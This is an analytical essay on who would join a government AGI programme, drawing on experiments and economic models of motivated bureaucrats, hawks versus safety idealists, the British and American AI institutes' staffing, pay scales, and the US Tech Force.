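In the laboratory, Schneider and colleagues could change the morality of a job while keeping everything else the same. Participants first played a game in which they could earn more by lying about the roll of a die, at the expense of another person and a charity. The researchers classed those who lied for gain as having low moral concern and almost everyone else as having high moral concern.

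In the first laboratory market, 240 participants competed in groups of six for work advising a client. The advice was honest in some groups, while in others the job was to recommend the one option that would cost the client money and take a malaria treatment away from a child. Almost everyone applied for the honest work. Low-concern people applied for the dishonest work 91% of the time, compared with 62% for high-concern people, and got it 27 percentage points more often. The dishonest work paid about 2.6 Swiss francs more per round than the honest work, whose wage settled near 2.90 francs.

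In that market, a job did no harm if nobody took it, so refusing could do some good. Schneider and colleagues removed this reason for refusing in a second market with 354 participants. Each group had four jobs per round, and a computer did any that the participants refused. In the harmful version of the job, a worker had to choose a false statement about gun deaths for Americans to read in a later survey. The worker also had to move 0.60 francs of donations from a gun-safety charity to the National Rifle Association, a gun-rights group that most participants disliked. Workers could pay 0.20 francs of their own money to move only 0.40 francs, but the computer never did this.

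High-concern people applied for this job 79% of the time, compared with 97% for low-concern people, who got the work 21.5 percentage points more often. When the job was to move money towards gun safety, the two groups applied about equally often. High-concern people avoided harmful work but did not seek out good work. Anyone who cared only about the result should have been as keen to take the harmful job as one with an equal chance to do good, so it seems that many high-concern people did not want to take part in the harm themselves, even if their refusal prevented none of it.

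By refusing the job, high-concern workers probably made the outcome slightly worse by their own standards. Across the harmful and beneficial versions of the job, high-concern workers paid for the better outcome 40% of the time and low-concern workers 16% of the time. Each full transfer moved the balance between the two groups by 1.20 francs and each reduced transfer by 0.80, because one group lost what the other gained. At those rates, a high-concern worker would shift the balance by about 1.04 francs per job and a low-concern replacement by about 1.14.

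In the study by Schneider and colleagues, workers in the harmful job chose to pay to reduce the harm about 34% of the time, while workers in the beneficial job chose to pay to increase the benefit only 17% of the time. The researchers had expected the opposite, because the harmful job attracted people with less moral concern. Higher wages may explain part of the gap. When the researchers adjusted for wages, it fell from 17 percentage points to 10 and was no longer statistically significant. People in the harmful job may also have paid to ease their consciences, while those in the beneficial job may have felt they had already done enough. Both explanations are guesses that the researchers made after seeing the results.

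A survey of the first market's participants was consistent with the experiments. Participants rated how willing they would be to work for 26 well-known companies and in 20 industries. The low- and high-concern groups differed little on neutral employers, but the low-concern group was more willing to work for employers that other people considered immoral.

These findings apply best to researchers who think a state AGI programme would be wrong. In the model, everyone agrees how immoral a job is, but AI researchers would disagree about this one. A patriot might see it as a duty and a pacifist might see it as a crime, yet both might report a die roll honestly. The experiments are therefore not evidence that people who join defence projects are less moral than those who refuse. They do suggest that a researcher who considered the programme wrong might stay out even if she were convinced she could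 make it safer, leaving her place to someone less careful.

The results on harm reduction are more encouraging, because they suggest that people who take a job they have doubts about may still be willing to pay for precautions. However, a precaution in the experiment cost only about a fifth of what the harmful job paid in the later rounds and annoyed nobody, whereas one in an AGI programme might delay the work by a month and annoy a manager.

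### How hawks and patriots differ

If the firmest objectors stayed away, security hawks and patriots would make up more of the staff. Aiken and colleagues' survey suggests that the two motives appeal to different people. A greater threat from foreign adversaries would make 40% of those with a positive view of defence work more willing to do it, but only 9% of those with a negative view. The two groups chose every listed benefit at significantly different rates except civic duty. That comparison included only 34 people with a positive view and 17 with a negative one, so it could have missed a real difference. Still, a recruiting campaign about serving the public might reach some people whom a campaign about beating China would put off.

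Hawks may also be rarer among AI researchers than among the public. Zhang and colleagues asked researchers how important it was for companies and governments to manage each of 13 problems over the next ten years. Reducing the risks of US–China competition over AI came last, averaging 1.8 out of 3. The American public had given it 2.5. Hawks might also rate this low, though, if they cared more about winning the competition than about making it safer.

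Hawks and patriots could work side by side for years without anyone noticing a difference. Felix, a hawk, values the mission highly because he believes a rival state is close to AGI. Helen, a patriot, joined because her country asked for help. Suppose the intelligence agencies find that the rival is three years further behind than they thought. Felix would have much less reason to hurry and might accept more testing, unless he wants as large a lead as possible. Helen's reason for being there would not change, and she would wait to hear what the government wants.

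Suppose the president signs a treaty that pauses the largest training runs for six months. Helen would probably stop work even if she thought the treaty foolish. Felix might think it helped the rival and look for research just within the treaty's limits. If the president instead ordered the team to skip a safety test, both might comply, Felix because he feared delay and Helen because the order was lawful. A staff of patriots would tend to be as cautious as the officials above them, while a staff of hawks would respond more to news about the rival and might be harder for a cautious president to slow down.

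### The case for such recruits

There are good reasons to want people like these in a state AGI programme. Elected officials, unlike a private company's executives and engineers, answer to voters for how the country defends itself. The judges who ruled for the Pentagon in September took seriously the defence secretary's warning that an overly restricted model might shut down during an operation and cause the operation to fail. Brad Smith, Microsoft's president, defended his company's JEDI bid in 2018 partly by arguing that people who defend the country deserve its support. He also argued that working with the Pentagon would give Microsoft a part in the debate over responsible use. Staff who left would have less influence on that debate, at least from the inside.

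Hawks and patriots might also keep secrets better. They want their country to win, so they have little motive to help a rival, which could skip years of work by stealing the finished model. Strict rules about devices, visitors and conversations at home are also easier to enforce when staff believe in the reason for them. But hawks and patriots could still be careless, and a hawk who thought the government was moving too slowly might pass secrets to a sympathetic journalist or member of Congress.

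One argument for hiring people from military and intelligence work is that they are used to following procedures exactly, which would be useful in a laboratory where one skipped check could let a dangerous system loose. Some of this discipline would come from the organisation rather than the kind of person who joins it, so a programme might be able to teach it to engineers from private companies. Voss and Ryseff (2022), in *Comparing the Organizational Cultures of the Department of Defense and Silicon Valley*, pointed out that researchers would need to track the Pentagon's culture over time to learn whether its leaders were succeeding in changing it. But discipline also makes people quicker to carry out a bad order. Yoshua Bengio, a Canadian pioneer of modern AI who opposes its military use, has worried that military organisations "put duty before morality".

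Obedience to elected officials is also a weaker safeguard where the law has not caught up with the technology. A former chief risk officer of a government agency, writing for CNAS (2026), a Washington think tank, argued that officials should ask whether a use of technology is wise as well as lawful, and thought that national security agencies had to be open enough about their technology to keep the public's trust. A patriot who carried out every lawful order would make the programme answerable to the president. It would answer to voters as well only if Congress and the courts knew what those orders were, and in a classified project they would depend largely on the programme's own officials to tell them.

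## Safety idealists and others who join to change the programme

Disagreeing with a programme keeps some researchers out but can lead others to apply. Suppose the leaders of a state AGI programme want speed, and the holder of one engineering post decides how long to test each new model. Karl, a security hawk, would test for two weeks, Jack for six, and Ingrid, a safety idealist, for ten. Ingrid would give up $20,000 a year for each extra week of testing, Karl would give up the same amount to avoid it, and Jack is indifferent. The post pays each of them $60,000 a year less than their current job.

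If Ingrid, Karl and Jack all turned the post down, someone else would take it and test for about six weeks. Ingrid would test for four weeks longer than that, and Karl for four weeks less. Each values that change at $80,000, so both apply, even though Karl agrees with the programme's leaders and Ingrid does not. Jack would change nothing and lose $60,000, so he stays in his current job.

Causes other than safety could also bring in people like Ingrid. A civil libertarian, for example, might apply hoping to keep the system from being used for domestic surveillance. If the government ordered the programme to be cautious, Karl would be the one joining to change it.

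### Prendergast's two cutoffs

*The Motivation and Bias of Bureaucrats* (Prendergast, 2007) models this kind of choice. An official in the model makes decisions about members of the public, such as whether to grant someone a benefit. Careful work makes the right decision more likely but takes effort. Applicants know how much they care about the result, but the employer does not, and picks at random from whoever applies. Applicants care about the result whether or not they get the job, so they compare what they would do in it with what someone else would do if hired instead.

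The 2004 draft of *The Motivation and Bias of Bureaucrats* contains the algebra, and this section uses a simplified notation. Let *v* be how much an applicant values the result the employer wants; it is negative for someone who opposes that result. A careful official decides correctly with probability *h*, a careless one with the lower probability *l*, and the likely replacement with probability *a*, which is between *l* and *h*. Careful work requires effort *d* from the official. The employer checks a share *ρ* of decisions and pays the wage *w* only when a check finds the decision correct, a harsh rule that stands in for the threat of dismissal. The stakes, *k*, are larger when a correct decision matters more to the person affected, and shrink towards zero as the employer checks, and so corrects, more of the decisions.

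If other jobs pay nothing extra, someone who would work carefully applies when

*v* > (*d* − *hρw*) / ((*h* − *a*) × *k*),

and someone who would be careless applies when

*v* < *lρw* / ((*a* − *l*) × *k*).

The upper cutoff is the part of the burden of effort that pay does not offset, divided by how much more good the official would do than a replacement. The lower cutoff is a careless official's expected pay, divided by how much more harm she would do than a replacement. People between the cutoffs stay away. They care enough to mind taking the job from someone who would do it better, but not enough to find careful work worth the effort.

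For example, let *h* be 0.9, *l* 0.5, *a* 0.7, *ρ* 0.2 and *k* 1, with an effort cost of 10 and a wage of 20. The upper cutoff is 32 and the lower one is 10, so anyone with a *v* between 10 and 32 stays out. The employer gets the people it most wants and the people it least wants. Prendergast calls this bifurcated selection. An agency told to restrict welfare payments might attract both people who dislike claimants and people who hope to protect them.

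The lower cutoff in the example is above zero, so the careless group includes people who do not care either way and join for the pay. An AGI programme that paid much less than private companies would lose most of them, and the opponents who still applied would care a great deal.

The model produces this split only under certain conditions. Applicants must have strong feelings about the work, so Prendergast doubts that the model describes driving-licence offices. The post must also give its holder real discretion, and the employer must leave many mistakes uncorrected. If the employer checked everything, *k* would be zero and only pay would affect who applied. The wage must also be low enough that some people decline. In the example, the cutoffs meet at a wage of about 36, above which everyone applies and the staff are a random sample of the people who could do the job.

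### How higher pay can lower motivation

A higher wage makes people already in the job work harder, because they have more to lose. It also changes who applies. If the wage in the example rises from 20 to 30, the upper cutoff falls from 32 to 23 and the lower one rises from 10 to 15. Careful people gain more from the rise because they are paid more often, so their cutoff, the upper one, moves further.

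The overall effect on the staff depends on how many people are near each cutoff. Suppose there are 10 people for each unit of *v* between 23 and 32, and 30 for each unit between 10 and 15. The higher wage then attracts 90 people who would be careful and 150 who would not. If half the applicants were careful before, fewer than half are now. This ignores the newcomers' effect on *a*, which Prendergast assumes is small. Average motivation can fall in the same way, because many of the newcomers come mainly for the money.

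Prendergast made this a main result of the 2004 draft, but it does not appear in the published version's abstract. A pay rise can have this effect, but not every pay rise should be expected to. In *Losing Prosociality in the Quest for Talent?* (2020), Ashraf, Bandiera and colleagues found that advertising career benefits for a health job in Zambia attracted less public-spirited applicants only among the less talented.

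### Would hawks and idealists really both apply?

Opponents in Prendergast's model do harm by being careless. An idealist in an AGI programme would more likely work hard at something her managers wanted less of, such as extra tests. The argument still holds as long as her presence changes the result.

Ingrid's effect on the programme depends on who else would take the job. If most applicants were hawks, the likely replacement might test for only three weeks. Ingrid would then add seven weeks of testing, which she values at $140,000. Karl would remove just one week, worth $20,000 to him, and would no longer apply for the sake of influence, though he might still want to be part of the effort. A one-sided pool of applicants therefore gives people on the other side more reason to join, but only if they know who else is applying, which would be hard to find out in a secret programme.

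If the project appeals mainly to hawks and safety idealists, a small part of the field could dominate the applications. In a hypothetical field of 6,000 researchers, 300 are strong hawks and 300 are strong idealists. If half of each group applied but only 1% of everyone else did, the pool would contain 150 hawks, 150 idealists and 54 others, so a tenth of the field would supply about 85% of the applicants.

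Security clearance could change that balance. If it removed two-thirds of the idealists and nobody else, hawks would outnumber them three to one. Questions about foreign contacts could exclude more safety researchers than hawks if the researchers had more foreign colleagues, even though a clearance investigation doesn't test opinions about AI. Nobody has published figures on this.

Employers can also find out about motives more easily than Prendergast assumes. Many AI researchers with strong views on safety have published them, so officials can read those views before making an offer. The best-known idealists would be the easiest to turn away. Less prominent ones might get in unnoticed, but mostly to junior posts, where they would decide little and so have little reason to take a pay cut. Prendergast's model fits senior posts best, but employers check the pasts of candidates for those posts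 most closely.

Some employers would want a sceptic. Prendergast's model also covers decisions where applicants want approval whether or not they deserve it. Applicants who are wrongly refused will complain, so the employer can correct the mistake, but those who are wrongly approved keep quiet. The employer therefore gets the most accurate decisions by hiring officials who are unsympathetic to the applicants. A programme's safety testers would be in a similar position, because engineers would protest about a false alarm but might never mention a danger the testers had missed. Testers like Ingrid could therefore suit a director who wanted accurate tests, even one in a hurry, but not a director who wanted only a quick approval.

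Another objection is that people may care about what they take part in as well as the result. Prendergast points out that the model implies pacifists should want to join an army, since they would kill fewer people than the soldiers they replaced. Few pacifists do. The laboratory participants who avoided harmful work even when someone else would do it behaved more like pacifists than like Ingrid.

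Forand, Ujhelyi and Ting (2022), in *Bureaucrats and Policies in Equilibrium Administrations*, built a model around this kind of motive. Officials in it enjoy working on policies close to their own ideal and dislike working on distant ones. If only one policy were possible, a person would join when

general wish to serve − distance from the policy ≥ extra pay in the private sector,

so the staff would be the policy's supporters and there would be no second group of opponents. Elections complicate this. Someone who dislikes the present government's policy may still join if she expects another party to win, and do as little as possible until then. A safety idealist might join a hasty programme on the same reasoning and wait for a more cautious president.

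Which model fits better may depend on rank. Forand and colleagues considered ordinary officials, each with too little influence to affect the result, and set aside senior officials who might affect it. A junior engineer who could not change the testing schedule would have little to weigh against her dislike of the work, while the head of testing might put up with work she disliked in order to influence it.

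### Discretion as a form of pay

Officials also decide whether to stay in government and whether to learn the job properly. Gailmard and Patty's *Slackers and Zealots* (2007) models both decisions. A legislature first chooses how far an official may move policy from the legislature's own choice. The official may be a "zealot", who cares about policy, or a "slacker", who cares only about material rewards. Either can invest *c* to become an expert, which lets her see and correct for events that would otherwise push policy off course. Later she can take a private job that pays *w*, more than the government wage *r*.

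Slackers never pay for expertise, and they leave as soon as they can. A zealot who has become an expert stays if

value of her influence ≥ (*w* − *r*) + *z* × *c*,

where *z* is the share of zealots among potential officials. The value of her influence is how much better policy would be, in her eyes, if she ran it as an expert than if an untrained newcomer with less discretion did. In the authors' phrase, "discretion is a substitute for money, but only for zealots".

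The legislature accepts a biased expert because an uninformed official can be worse. Suppose chance events push policy three units to one side of the legislature's target or the other, and the expert's own ideal is one unit from the target. An official who knew nothing would always miss by three units, while an expert who was free to set policy would always miss by one. In this model, the legislature can have experts with their own agenda or officials with no expertise, but it cannot have neutral experts.

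All the zealots in the model want the same policy. An AGI programme that gave its staff a lot of discretion would appeal to both Karl and Ingrid, and its leaders might not like how some of the staff used that discretion. A programme that gave its staff very little discretion might keep neither Karl nor Ingrid.

AI researchers would already have strong general skills when they joined, so the model applies only to knowledge that is worth more inside the programme than outside, such as how a secret system behaved when an earlier training run went wrong. Gailmard and Patty found that the more secure a zealot's job is, the more she will give up to gain such knowledge. An idealist who expected to be dismissed after a year might never learn the system well enough to find its worst flaws.

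The term *z* × *c* means that an expert is less likely to stay when zealots are common, because each zealot can leave and count on another to take over. Idealists might therefore be more willing to leave if they thought many others were like them.

### Who joined Britain's institute

The best evidence that safety-minded researchers will work for a government comes from Britain. Rishi Sunak, then prime minister, announced the AI Safety Institute in November 2023 to test advanced models for dangerous abilities. In February 2025 the government renamed it the AI Security Institute. The institute says it has more than 100 technical staff and £66 million a year.

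The institute's staff come from intelligence agencies, universities and technology companies, according to The New York Times' *Inside the British lab hunting for dangers lurking in AI* (2026). Those below senior leadership can earn up to £145,000 a year, about $195,000. Many turned down multimillion-dollar packages at AI companies, and some called the job a "tour of duty". The institute's chair, the investor Ian Hogarth, sold an early stake in Anthropic to avoid a conflict of interest. The stake would later have risen enormously in value.

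Geoffrey Irving, who had led safety teams at OpenAI and Google DeepMind, joined AISI as research director. He gave two main reasons in *Why I joined AISI*: safety research was moving too slowly compared with AI itself, and too few senior researchers were helping governments to coordinate. He had also felt uneasy at AI companies because safety work there could speed up AI in general, and he was relieved to do work he was confident was good. That unease would have made his old job worth less to him than its salary suggested, so other idealists may also be easier to persuade to leave a company than their pay implies.

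But the same unease would discourage people from joining a state AGI programme. The British institute tests other people's models and does not build its own. A researcher who left a company because she feared speeding up AI might object even more to a government project to build AGI. The institute's staff also agree with its purpose, which in Prendergast's terms makes them the people the employer most wants. Their willingness to join is therefore no evidence that opponents of a hasty programme would apply to it.

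In *Reflections on AISI*, Irving later described the institute as the first place he had worked that was "so uniformly filled" with people who took AI seriously and wanted to improve the world. This is one insider's impression, and the post also encouraged readers to apply. But an employer with modest pay and a strong mission would plausibly attract staff with similar motives.

Some of them gained influence. In his first days Irving advised on the wording of the Seoul commitments, a set of safety promises that AI companies made in 2024. Jade Leung, who had led OpenAI's governance team, became the institute's chief technology officer and, in August 2025, the prime minister's AI adviser (Markson, *PM picks former OpenAI exec as new AI adviser*, 2025). The institute's two most recent directors came from elsewhere in government. Adam Beaumont, the interim director, had been the chief AI officer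 of GCHQ, Britain's signals intelligence agency. Henry de Zoete, an entrepreneur who had advised the government for years and helped to set up the institute, took over in August 2026, according to UKTN's *AI Security Institute adds new executives to top team* (2026).

Keeping idealists may be harder than attracting them. Irving left in 2026, for family reasons, to start a nonprofit in California. Its founding team includes other researchers from the institute's alignment team, which worked on making AI systems behave as intended, and it hopes to have 40 to 80 staff within two years (*Resolution (fka Sequent)*). It soon had a $160 million grant from Coefficient Giving, a philanthropic funder, and was offering pay "well above nonprofit and academic norms", according to *Announcing our USD160m grant from Coefficient Giving*. A state programme would have to compete with such offers for the same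 people, and could lose several of them at once to a single employer.

### The American institute

The United States set up its own AI Safety Institute in November 2023 inside the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), a government agency that develops measurements and technical standards. In early 2024 the institute was expected to appoint Paul Christiano, a leading safety researcher who had helped develop how AI models are trained from human feedback. Some NIST staff and scientists threatened to resign over the plan, according to VentureBeat's *NIST staffers revolt against potential appointment of effective altruist AI researcher*. Effective altruism is a movement that tries to do the most good with limited resources, and many of its members worry about AI.

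The report relied on at least two anonymous sources. Commerce Secretary Gina Raimondo made Christiano head of AI safety anyway, as NIST announced in *U.S. Commerce Secretary Gina Raimondo Announces Expansion of U.S. AI Safety Institute*. Ars Technica then found no public sign that anyone at NIST was thinking of leaving, and the Commerce Department would not comment on staffing. The episode is weak evidence of a revolt, but it suggests that a safety idealist could put off some colleagues, who might see the idealist's sense of urgency as a threat to the agency's neutrality.

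In June 2025 the Trump administration renamed the institute the Center for AI Standards and Innovation, dropping the word "safety", and Howard Lutnick, the new commerce secretary, promised that such standards would no longer hold innovators back. Someone who had joined to make AI safer could now find that her employer had other priorities. A change like this can turn staff into opponents of a programme they didn't join to oppose. It can also lead them to quit, because the job is no longer the one they accepted.

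In April 2026 the Commerce Department chose Collin Burns, a former researcher at Anthropic and OpenAI, to lead the centre, then replaced him while he was still settling in. The department said only that it had decided to move in a different direction (Mitchell, 2026, *Trump Admin Changes Plan to Tap Former Anthropic Researcher*). Representative Ro Khanna (2026), a Democrat, wrote to Lutnick that Burns had lasted four days and that many people blamed the administration's hostility to Anthropic. If they were right, officials treated his former employer as a sign of what he might do. Such screening would exclude many safety researchers whatever their own views, because so many have worked at the same few companies.

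Burns's replacement, Chris Fall, had run the Energy Department's Office of Science in Trump's first term. He resigned in July after three months, according to Axios' *Scoop* (2026). In November the centre still had no permanent leader, had lost other staff and had a budget of $10 million a year, about an eighth of the British institute's (ABC News' *Staff at the US center for AI safety* (2026)). By then it had another new name, the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence.

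The remaining staff also had less freedom to act. In June, Senator Ted Budd asked the White House about reports that the centre had been ordered to stop publishing its test results (*CAISI Letter*, 2026). By November the centre had stopped publishing them. Publication is one of the few ways testers with no power over companies can affect what happens, so the job would now appeal less to someone who wanted to change things.

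However, the administration planned to move three of the centre's senior officials to the White House, according to a report by The Information cited in Reuters' *US AI testing agency officials to move to White House* (2026). Former officials told the Associated Press that the centre's staff had been asked to report informally to a White House office. Critics feared political interference, while others thought the centre might gain prominence and money. A few people might gain influence over policy while their colleagues lost the freedom to publish.

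### Enough of them, in the right posts?

Britain's experience suggests that a government could recruit dozens of safety-minded researchers for work they believed in, but it is much less certain how many would join a state AGI programme. In a programme of 300, about three people might come from the most cautious 5% of the field if caution made researchers less willing to join, or about 42 if it made them more willing.

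Suppose a panel of ten randomly chosen staff reviews each large training run. The chance that the panel includes at least one very cautious person is about 10% if the programme has three such people and about 78% if it has 42. Real assignments would not be random. Idealists would ask for safety work, which would put more of them on these panels, but a manager in a hurry might keep them off.

The seniority of idealists could matter more than their number. One whose signature was needed before each run could affect far more important decisions than forty working as junior engineers. Irving and Leung reached senior posts because British ministers wanted expert advice on risk, and Christiano reached one under an administration that had founded a safety institute. Burns lost his under an administration in dispute with his former employer. A programme whose leaders cared mainly about speed would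 probably employ some idealists, but it would be less likely to give them the power to slow it down, unless the leaders wanted someone to look for reasons to stop.

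## Pay, outside options and the less employable

Some researchers turned down multimillion-dollar packages to work for Britain's institute, but a less employable recruit has no better offer to give up by joining a government programme. If a state AGI programme attracted mostly less employable people, it might be short of talent, and its staff might be reluctant to argue with their managers.

Some people have few outside offers because they are weak researchers. Others can't move to another city, have just been laid off, or know a great deal about something companies don't need. An employer who knows only that a candidate has no other offers can't tell which reason applies.

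### What a flat pay scale does

Governments usually pay by grade, so two people in the same grade earn about the same even if one is far better at the work. Private pay in AI rises steeply with ability. Suppose a government laboratory pays everyone $200,000 a year. Laura, a good engineer, and Martin, an exceptional researcher, would each give up $150,000 a year for the mission, after allowing for the deterrents. Some years ago, companies would have paid Laura $220,000 and Martin $340,000, so both would have joined the laboratory. Now companies would pay Laura $300,000 and Martin $2 million. Laura still joins, but Martin would have to give up $1.8 million a year, which is $1.65 million more than he is willing to. Paying everyone in the laboratory another $50,000 would not change his mind.

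Something similar happened in the US in the late twentieth century. In *The Wage Structure and the Sorting of Workers into the Public Sector* (2002), George Borjas applied Roy's idea to government jobs. He found that the gap between high and low earners widened faster in the private sector than in government, and that highly skilled workers became more likely to end up in private jobs.

This does not mean that government staff are poorly qualified. *Public Employment Redux* (Garibaldi, Gomes and Sopraseuth, 2020) showed that the US public sector disproportionately hires educated workers. The same pattern holds within industries and within two-thirds of detailed occupations, so it is not only because governments employ so many teachers. But education is a rough measure. Even if Laura and Martin had the same degree from the same university, a government with a flat pay scale would still lose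 Martin.

A few people like Martin would join anyway, and they would be unusually motivated. Ashraf and colleagues explain why in the model behind their Zambian experiment. They assume that ability and the wish to help others are unrelated in the population, and that private pay rises faster with ability than the value of the government job does. An able person then applies only if she cares a great deal about the work, because she would be giving up much higher pay. As a result, ability and motivation are correlated among the ablest applicants.

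Suppose the field has 5,000 people like Laura and 200 like Martin, and that half of each group would give up $100,000 a year for the mission but only 2% would give up $1.8 million. The laboratory could then hire from 2,500 people like Laura and four like Martin. Its managers would probably give those four the hardest problems and considerable authority. Low pay could therefore leave a programme with engineers of fairly ordinary motives working under scientists with a very strong commitment to the mission, who might be security hawks or safety idealists.

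### What happened when governments offered more

Two field experiments tested what a government gets by making recruits a better offer. In 2011 the Mexican government wanted 350 community development agents to work in some of the country's poorest and most violent areas. *Strengthening State Capabilities* (Dal Bó, Finan and Rossi, 2012) studied the recruitment drive, which randomly varied the advertised salary across recruitment sites. The salary was 5,000 pesos a month at 65 sites and 3,750 at the other 41, according to *The Role of Financial Incentives in Recruiting Public Sector Employees*, a summary by J-PAL, a research centre that specialises in such trials. Both were good wages for the area. The 2,254 applicants took a three-hour exam that covered intelligence, personality and interest in public service.

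The higher wage attracted people with better outside options. They had earned 22% more in their previous jobs than applicants at the low-wage sites, and scored 0.19 standard deviations higher on the intelligence test. They also scored 0.09 standard deviations higher on an index of public service motivation. Prendergast's result, that higher pay can lower average motivation, did not hold here.

More pay also helped fill unattractive postings. In the Mexican study, researchers offered jobs to eligible applicants at random. About 43% accepted at the low wage, and the high wage raised acceptance by 15 percentage points. Each extra ten kilometres from home cut acceptance by 2.7 points at the low wage but had almost no effect at the high wage. A government might therefore be able to pay engineers to work at a remote, guarded site. But distance is easier to compensate for than a moral objection,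 and the high wage in Mexico was only a third above the low one. Dal Bó and colleagues estimated that a 1% rise in pay increased the supply of workers by about 2%, but that figure is a poor guide when the private offer is ten times the public one.

J-PAL notes that the study did not check whether the better-qualified applicants did the job better. Ashraf and colleagues did check this in Zambia, where in 2010 the government was recruiting two health assistants for each of 167 rural communities. Posters for the same job asked "Want to serve your community?" in half of the 48 districts and promised skills and a route to better-paid medical jobs in the other half.

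The researchers wanted to know whether the posters changed who applied, so they had to make sure that later differences didn't come from only some staff expecting promotion. All the recruits trained together for a year and learned the same things about their prospects. To check that this had evened out their expectations, the researchers gave each recruit 50 beans to divide among cards describing the benefits of the job. At the start of training, those who had seen the career posters put 38% more weight on career opportunities than the others did. After training, the two groups' answers no longer differed significantly.

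The career posters attracted applicants with exam scores about a fifth of a standard deviation higher. Those applicants seemed slightly less public-spirited on average, but the difference was not statistically significant and did not appear among the most able. The local hiring panels gave most weight to ability, so their recruits were more able and just as public-spirited. Recruits from the career districts made 29% more household visits and held twice as many community meetings. In the communities they served, 30% more women gave birth at health centres and the share of young children who were underweight was 25% lower.

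This result depended a good deal on the panels' choices. If the panels had picked applicants at random, they might have gained ability and lost some motivation. An AGI programme would need interviewers who could recognise research talent, and a government with little AI expertise might have few.

The biggest difference is the workers' alternatives. Just over half of the Zambians with the necessary schooling had no job or worked unpaid, so the government did not have to outbid another employer for most of them. In Mexico, the government's offer was close to what applicants had been earning. Both experiments show that a modestly better offer can attract better candidates without driving away public-spirited ones, but neither tested whether a government could hire people that several rich companies wanted.

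### Honesty depends on who pays more

A government laboratory would also need staff who reported bad results truthfully. The evidence on whether honest people prefer government work differs by country. *Dishonesty and Selection into Public Service* (Hanna and Wang, 2017) found that Indian students who cheated on a simple laboratory task were more likely to want public sector jobs. Cheating on the task also predicted corrupt behaviour among civil servants. *Sustaining Honesty in Public Service* (Barfort, Harmon and colleagues, 2019) found that in Denmark, more honest people were more likely to want public sector jobs.

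In the Danish study, 862 students of law, economics or political science played a guessing game with 40 rounds. In each round, they thought of a number, watched a die roll on a screen and then reported what they had guessed. They earned two kroner, about 33 cents, for each correct guess and could lie without any risk of being caught. An honest player would expect about 6.7 correct guesses and would get ten or more only 12% of the time, but 73% of the students reported ten or more. From these scores, Barfort and colleagues estimated that students who ranked public administration among their top two careers cheated 36% of the time, compared with 46% for the others.

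Pay is a plausible reason for the difference between the countries. Danish graduates in these subjects start on about 5,000 kroner a month less in government than in the private sector, whereas many developing countries pay their officials well above private wages. People who care a lot about money would then avoid government in Denmark and seek it out in countries like India. In the Danish study, by Barfort and colleagues, students who thought pay especially important cheated more and were less interested in public service. When students were asked to choose between jobs at various salaries, the gap in honesty between those who chose government and those who chose the private sector shrank as government pay rose, and it reversed once government paid at least 10,000 kroner a month more. These choices were hypothetical, and the estimates at the extremes are imprecise because few students picked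 the worse-paid sector when the pay difference was large.

A flat pay scale could produce both patterns in one laboratory. Someone like Martin would earn far less in government than at a company, so anyone in his position who cared mainly about money would stay away. But a weak engineer whose best private offer is $120,000 would want a $200,000 government post if money were the main concern. Self-selection might then follow the Danish pattern among top researchers and the Indian pattern among less employable recruits.

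Hiring for ability would probably not solve this problem. Hanna and Wang found that choosing the most able applicants would not change how corruptible the people hired were on average, and the Danish researchers found no link between school grades and cheating. The dice games also measure only one kind of dishonesty. A scientist who would never lie for two kroner might still play down a worrying test result because she believed her country could not risk a delay.

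### The US Tech Force

The US Tech Force is the largest current test of whether the federal government can hire technical staff. It offers early-career engineers two-year posts at roughly $130,000 to $200,000 a year. According to Nextgov/FCW's *Tech Force set out to hire 1,000 technologists last year* (2026), the government launched it in December 2025 after pushing out almost 20,000 technology employees, and hoped to have a first group of 1,000 perhaps as early as March. By late May it had hired about 200 people, and about ten of them had started work. Its director hoped for 300 to 500 by the end of the summer (FedScoop, 2026). About 60 had started by June and about 500 by mid-November, half the original target, according to FedScoop's *Scott Kupor says OPM has 500 Tech Force engineers* (2026).

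There was no shortage of applicants, so these numbers don't necessarily mean that good engineers are unwilling to work for the government. In a memo of 2 June, *Current OPM Cross-Government Hiring Actions*, Kupor (2026) told agencies that 1,829 qualified technology candidates, including those from Tech Force, were ready for them to hire. In July, the Pentagon closed applications for its cyber apprenticeships early after more than 15,000 people applied (Graham 2026, *Pentagon closes cyber apprenticeship applications early after receiving over 15,000*).

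The delays seem to have come mostly from the government's own procedures. Kupor told Nextgov/FCW he was learning that government hiring takes time. Dawn Zimmer, the Energy Department's chief information officer, complained of lengthy onboarding. Pete Waterman, who runs a federal programme that checks the security of cloud services, wrote in a post that the hiring preference for military veterans had made Tech Force hiring difficult. He spent some time on administrative leave because of what he wrote.

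Five hundred engineers is also a lot compared with earlier schemes. The Biden administration's AI Talent Surge hired about 250 people in a year, and the US Digital Corps, another scheme for early-career staff, had 70 fellows in its 2024 group, according to LawAI's *US Tech Force*. Unlike in some of those efforts, agencies hire Tech Force staff directly, Kupor said when the scheme began (Federal News Network's *OPM seeks early-career talent for ‘Tech Force’ federal hiring initiative*, 2025). That may give the recruits more influence in their agencies, but it also means each agency's paperwork can delay them.

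None of this shows that the recruits are good. Candidates the personnel office considers qualified have only met a minimum standard, and nobody has published a comparison of the people who joined Tech Force with those who turned it down. Slow hiring can also weaken a group of applicants, because the best candidates get other offers while they wait. Suppose 500 strong candidates and 500 weaker ones are waiting to start, and each month 20% of the remaining strong candidates and 5% of the remaining weaker ones take other jobs. After six months, about 131 strong candidates and 368 weaker ones would be left. The strong candidates' share would have fallen from half to about a quarter, even if nobody in the government preferred weaker candidates.

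Tech Force is a better guide to hiring someone like Laura than someone like Martin. An early-career software engineer might earn about as much in government as in many private jobs, but a leading AI researcher would take an enormous pay cut. The Pentagon's track, War Force, is closer to the work an AGI programme would need. It set out in July to recruit hundreds of engineers with skills including AI and machine learning (Jamison, 2026, *OPM, DOW Launch War Force Recruiting Initiative*). Even there, most of the work is likely to be applying existing AI systems.

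### Staff who cannot afford to leave

Poor outside options could affect how staff behave as well as how good they are. Suppose a manager asks two engineers, Nora and Oscar, to sign a test report that leaves out a worrying result. Each would pay $30,000 to avoid signing and thinks refusing carries a 40% chance of dismissal. Nora's next best job is worth $20,000 a year less to her, so refusing has an expected cost of $8,000 in the first year. Oscar's is worth $150,000 a year less to him, so his expected cost is $60,000. So Nora refuses and Oscar signs, although they dislike the request equally.

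On a flat pay scale, the employees with the worst private offers would lose the most salary by leaving. Raising everyone's pay would attract some people with better options, but it would also increase the salary these employees would lose if they were dismissed. Resigning in protest is one of the few ways an employee can put pressure on a manager, and these employees can hardly use it.

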